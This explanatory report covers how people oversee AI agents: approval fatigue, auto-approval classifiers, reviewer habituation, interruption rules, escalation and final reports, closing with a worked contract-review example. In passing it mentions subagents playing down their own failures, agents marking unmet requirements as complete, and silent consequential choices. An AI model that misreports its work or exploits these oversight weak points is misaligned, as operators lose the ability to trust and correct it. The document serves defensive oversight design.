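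The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the study when it made the classifier the default. The 89 per cent doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is harder to explain by low stakes alone, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Many users avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, traces harm in 80 of its 290 reports to users having switched on automatic approval, and in 31 to uninformative prompts. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A system that learns permissions from past approvals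 could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over a similar period in the same repositories, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

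Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose. But better code would also need fewer comments. They acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly, so the study can't show whether reviewers let more defects through.

### How oversight changes with experience

Users can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it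 finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher interruption rate as a move from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections. Users who approve actions automatically also have to interrupt to stop a bad one, while users who approve each step can refuse it. The higher rate could partly reflect this difference, so it doesn't show that experienced users catch more problems.

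Users' reasons for interrupting Claude suggest what operators want to know. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and in 12 per cent of its stops it asked for missing credentials or access. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified these cases, and the data don't show whether its questions came at the right moments.

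### Clean results and confident reviewers

Monitoring is hardest when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the checks that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

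Most participants did try to check the code, but often in a way that couldn't reveal the defect:

| Progress on the 71 hidden defects | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more in other ways. In 23 cases, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. A notice that specifies exactly what the operator should examine would therefore help more than a general warning to be careful.

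A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a defect-free task came in between. The second group had six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the decline as suggestive.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether better displays would help. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that works in a web browser. One task in the first study was to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. The information was in the trace, but participants found the trace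 long and repetitive.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. Participants identified wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The flowchart showed little beyond the agent's overall process, and some participants accepted a wrong answer because that process seemed reasonable.

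In the final study, participants used either the ordinary trace or one with requirements and assumptions added. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new display. With the new display they found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). Requirements that the agent's trace wrongly recorded as complete still got a green tick, which may have raised their confidence. Ticks should therefore come from the harness's own checks.

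Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentGUI* that users of their interface found key parts of a trace 38 per cent faster. That saves time once the operator knows what to look for, but someone still has to decide which problems deserve attention during the run.

### When to interrupt

Eric Horvitz's research on notifications treats their timing as a decision under uncertainty. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises it, the decision depends on how critical the message is, the expected delay, the person's state of attention and the cost of interrupting. A simple version is enough for an agent run. Let $q$ be the probability that the problem is real, $L$ the loss for each hour it continues, $w$ the hours until the operator would read about it in the next summary, and $C$ the cost of an interruption. The harness should interrupt if

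$$qLw>C.$$

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that a subagent has stalled, a stall costs $40 an hour, and interrupting the operator costs $30. If the next summary is six hours away, waiting for it costs $0.6\times40\times6=144$ dollars on average, so the harness should interrupt. If the summary is one hour away, waiting costs $24 on average, so the harness can hold the notice for the summary. The two costs are equal when the summary is $30/(0.6\times40)=1.25$ hours away.

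The probability that an alert is real should come from the detector's record, not from a model's stated confidence. Only 8 per cent of alerts from the first detector in the alert table are real, so an alert about a $40-an-hour problem wouldn't justify an interruption even if it would otherwise wait six hours, at an expected cost of about $20. With the third detector, the same wait would have an expected cost of about $114. Cutting false alarms therefore allows the harness to report more real problems immediately.

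A quick test can also spare the operator an interruption. Suppose the harness can find out in one minute whether the subagent has stalled. The delay costs about 40 cents on average. Four times in ten, the test shows that nothing is wrong and avoids a $30 interruption, for an average saving of $12. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) similarly describes the choice to ask a user for clarification as weighing the value of the answer against the cost of the interruption.

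In this rule, $L$ should include only the loss that the operator could prevent, and $w$ should run until the operator reads the summary, which may be hours after the harness sends it. The rate of loss may also rise during the wait, because later steps can build on a wrong value. In that case, the rule needs the total loss over the wait in place of $Lw$.

The cost of interrupting varies too. Research summarised in *When2Talk* (2026) found that interruptions during an activity can cause more delay, errors and annoyance than those between activities. Holding the stall notice for ten minutes until the operator finishes a call would cost only $4 on average. $C$ should also allow for the attention an interruption takes away from later alerts, although this is difficult to measure.

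Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated that effect with 125 agent actions of varying risk. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first $C_r$ reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent:

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C_r)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. With $C_r=25$, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the system sent 64 per cent of all actions to the reviewer. At that level, 42 per cent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57 per cent when the reviewer had to check everything. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, so the 64 per cent is not a target for real systems. It does show how asking a person to check more can make a system less safe.

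### Irreversible actions

The rule assumes that the operator can still limit the damage after reading the next summary. If an agent is about to delete the only copy of a contract or send a letter, the operator has to decide before it acts. Let $m$ be the probability that the action is a mistake and $D$ the damage it would do. If $mD$ exceeds the cost of asking, including any delay, the harness should hold the action and ask the operator. With a 5 per cent chance of a mistake that would cost $10,000, the expected damage is $500, more than the $30 cost of an interruption. If nobody answers, the action must not go ahead.

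In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls through its public API, 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 steps an hour and asked for approval before each irreversible action would send eight requests an hour, enough for an operator to start approving them by habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers. An automatic check can approve routine cases within limits the operator sets in advance, and block actions the operator never allows.

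Operators can also approve related actions together as a plan before they happen. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also give the user more context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to send a supplier a letter might look harmless if it doesn't mention that the subagent has read only half the contract.

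### Severity, grouping and escalation

The harness can encode these decisions as a few severity levels. Ordinary code should assign the level, because a subagent that plays down its own failures could otherwise keep them from the operator.

| Level | When it applies | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | An irreversible action needs approval | Blocks the action and asks |
| Now | $qLw>C$ | Sends a message and waits for an answer |
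| Summary | The problem is open, but waiting costs less than interrupting | Adds it to the next summary |
| Record | The harness fixed the problem and the result is unaffected | Keeps the details in the trace and reports a count |

A timeout followed by a successful retry can go in the lowest reporting level, but a substitution can't, even if the run continued, because it may have affected the result.

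The harness should calculate the loss for a group of related alerts, not for each alert. If one store fails for four subagents, the operator needs one notice that lists the four affected batches. If the harness assessed each stalled batch separately, each might fall below the threshold, and the harness would delay all four notices even though the combined loss justified an interruption. The harness can group alerts that have the same tool, failure reason and start time, and add new cases to the existing notice. It should keep the list of affected items because two faults can look alike at first. If some items recover after a repair and others don't, the harness should split the group.

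Rate limits protect against a fault that grouping misses. For example, the harness could send at most four immediate notices an hour and combine any others into one message that gives their number, highest severity and estimated cost. Reaching the limit is also a reason to tell the operator, because the system or its detectors are probably failing. The limit should never release a held action. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies a related approach in which agents have a fixed budget of user attention for each task. This encourages agents to choose their questions carefully, but the budget needs an exception for dangerous actions that come up after it runs out.

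An immediate notice also needs a plan for when nobody answers. The harness might try a second channel after ten minutes and a second person after another ten. If neither works, it should pause the affected subagents and let the others continue. Only an answer from a person should stop the escalation, because a delivery receipt doesn't show that anyone has read the message. The second channel must not share a filter with the first, or a quiet-hours setting could block both, as it did in Wu's system.

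When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent can't make progress alone. An unattended run needs an escalation plan for these approval requests.

### Scheduled summaries and the final report

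A regular summary lets the operator deal with less urgent problems together. Frequent summaries take more time to read, while infrequent ones leave problems open for longer. Suppose a summary costs $s$ to read, less urgent problems arise at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and each one costs $\ell_0$ an hour until the operator reads about it. With $T$ hours between summaries, a problem waits $T/2$ hours on average, so the hourly cost is

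$$\frac{s}{T}+\frac{\lambda\ell_0T}{2}.$$

The combined cost of reading summaries and leaving problems unnoticed is lowest when the operator gets a summary every $T=\sqrt{2s/(\lambda\ell_0)}$ hours, where $s$ is the cost of reading a summary, $\lambda$ is the number of problems that arise per hour, and $\ell_0$ is the hourly cost of an unnoticed problem. If reading a summary costs $10 and a problem that costs $2 an hour arises every two hours, the best interval is about four and a half hours. The cost changes slowly around this point, so choosing a convenient time, such as just before lunch, matters more than matching the interval exactly.

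Each summary should start with what has changed since the last one: new gaps, problems that have gotten worse, and decisions the operator needs to make. Progress and coverage can follow. The harness should send a summary even when there is nothing new, because otherwise the operator can't tell a quiet run from a broken reporting channel.

The final report should list gaps first, then substitutions and unresolved warnings, and then the findings. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants focused on the final result or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong, so an operator may miss a gap described on page six. Participants also valued a display that showed what the agent could not find. The report should distinguish these gaps from evidence that contradicts a finding, because the two need different follow-up.

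The orchestrator needs short reports as well. If 50 subagents each return 4,000 tokens of narrative and logs, they add 200,000 tokens to its context, whereas 300-token status records would add 15,000. When the context fills up, the harness has to summarise earlier work, which made loops more common in the *DeLoop* experiments. The harness should store the details outside the context and give the orchestrator the status fields with a link to the evidence. It should also store the lists of covered and missing items there, so that code can compare them without putting thousands of contract numbers into a model's context.

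### Does filtering bring silent failures back?

A filter that hides false alarms can also hide real problems. If the harness wrongly treats a substitution as harmless and records it only in the trace, the operator learns as little as if a model had left it out of a summary. The operator may even find the filter harder to question, because it suppresses the same kind of notice every time and having few notices is reassuring.

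When the harness suppresses notices, the system still needs to keep the full record for later investigation, but the operator may not read it during the run. The harness should therefore report how many notices it suppressed and why, for example "11 recovered problems: 10 timeouts, 1 stall". The operator could then see a sudden rise in one category without reading the individual notices.

A count of suppressed notices doesn't show whether the filter was right to suppress them, so the operator should also read a random sample. If all 20 notices sampled from a large collection are harmless, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of the rest are serious. With 60 harmless notices, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. The operator should check rare but dangerous categories separately, because a small random sample will probably miss them.

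These measures cover only problems that a detector catches. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors on consequential choices that an agent made during a long run without telling the user. For example, an agent that assumes "price rise" excludes new fees may raise no error. The operator still has to read some of the actual output, which is how people found about 70 per cent of the silent failures in Wu's system.

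The operator's attention needs checking too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time, and moving people between tasks to limit fatigue. Falling disagreement could mean either that reviewers are paying less attention or that the agent has improved. Planted errors would help distinguish the two, but there should be only a few, because reviewing them would use some of the attention that the scheme is meant to save.

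The most important safeguard is to include every gap in the final report and let the filter decide only when to tell the operator about it. Code compares the operator's list with the covered items and reports whatever is missing, regardless of severity. If the filter wrongly holds back news of an unread contract, the operator still learns by the end of the run that it wasn't reviewed.

### A 12-hour contract review

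Suppose the operator now has 6,000 contracts. Four subagents work from 08:00 to 20:00, together taking about 1,000 steps an hour, with one step to read each contract and another to mark it as checked. The operator will read summaries at noon and 16:00. The rates from the start of the section give about 60 real problems. The first detector would raise about 650 alerts during the run, and the stricter one with the same detection rate would raise about 114. About 54 of each detector's alerts would be real.

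The harness groups the 54 real alerts by cause: 12 blank contracts, 26 reviews by a fallback model, 10 timeouts, 4 expired logins and 2 stalls. The 60 false alarms come from three checks that flag short contracts as truncated. A stalled subagent costs $40 an hour, and an interruption costs $30.

| Time | Event | Expected cost of waiting | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 12 contracts are blank, even after a retry | $0.95\times\$3\times3\text{ h}\approx\$9$ | Lists them in the noon summary |
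| 10:00 | A fallback model starts to answer and reviews 26 contracts | $1\times\$5\times2\text{ h}=\$10$ | Lists them in the noon summary |
| 12:30 | The store rejects all four subagents' logins | $0.95\times\$160\times3.5\text{ h}=\$532$ | Alerts the operator |
| 14:10 | One subagent stalls, and a restart fixes it | None after the restart | Records it |
| 15:00 | Another subagent may have stalled | $0.6\times\$40\times1\text{ h}=\$24$ | Lists it in the 16:00 summary |
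| 17:00 | The system has 270 letters to suppliers ready | $0.05\times\$10{,}000=\$500$ if sent | Holds all the letters and asks once |

At 12:30 the operator is in a meeting. The harness tries a second channel at 12:40. At 12:50 it contacts a colleague, who renews the login. The subagents have lost 20 minutes, so the run ends at 20:20. The possible stall at 15:00 can wait for the summary. If it had started at 14:00, the expected cost would have been $48 and the harness would have sent an alert. At 16:00 the operator confirms the stall and restarts the subagent, which finishes its contracts by the end of the run.

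The operator doesn't answer the request about the letters, so the harness sends none of them. The final report begins:

```
Contracts on your list          6,000
Not reviewed                       12   The store returned no text [list]
Letters awaiting your decision    270   None sent [drafts]

Reviewed                        5,988
  by a substitute model            26   Safety classifier [list]
  flagged as possibly truncated    60   Three checks, unresolved [list]

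Recovered without a notice         11   10 timeouts, 1 stall [log]
```

Over 12 hours, the harness contacted the operator about two matters, the expired login and the letters. It put the other open problems in the summaries. The operator can open a few of the 60 flagged contracts, see that they are complete, and correct the three checks before the next run.

The detectors missed about six problems. If one of those problems had left a contract without a valid text, the coverage count would have revealed it. A wrong value inside a plausible contract would not appear in any of these lists, so the operator should still compare a sample of the 5,988 reviews with the original contracts.
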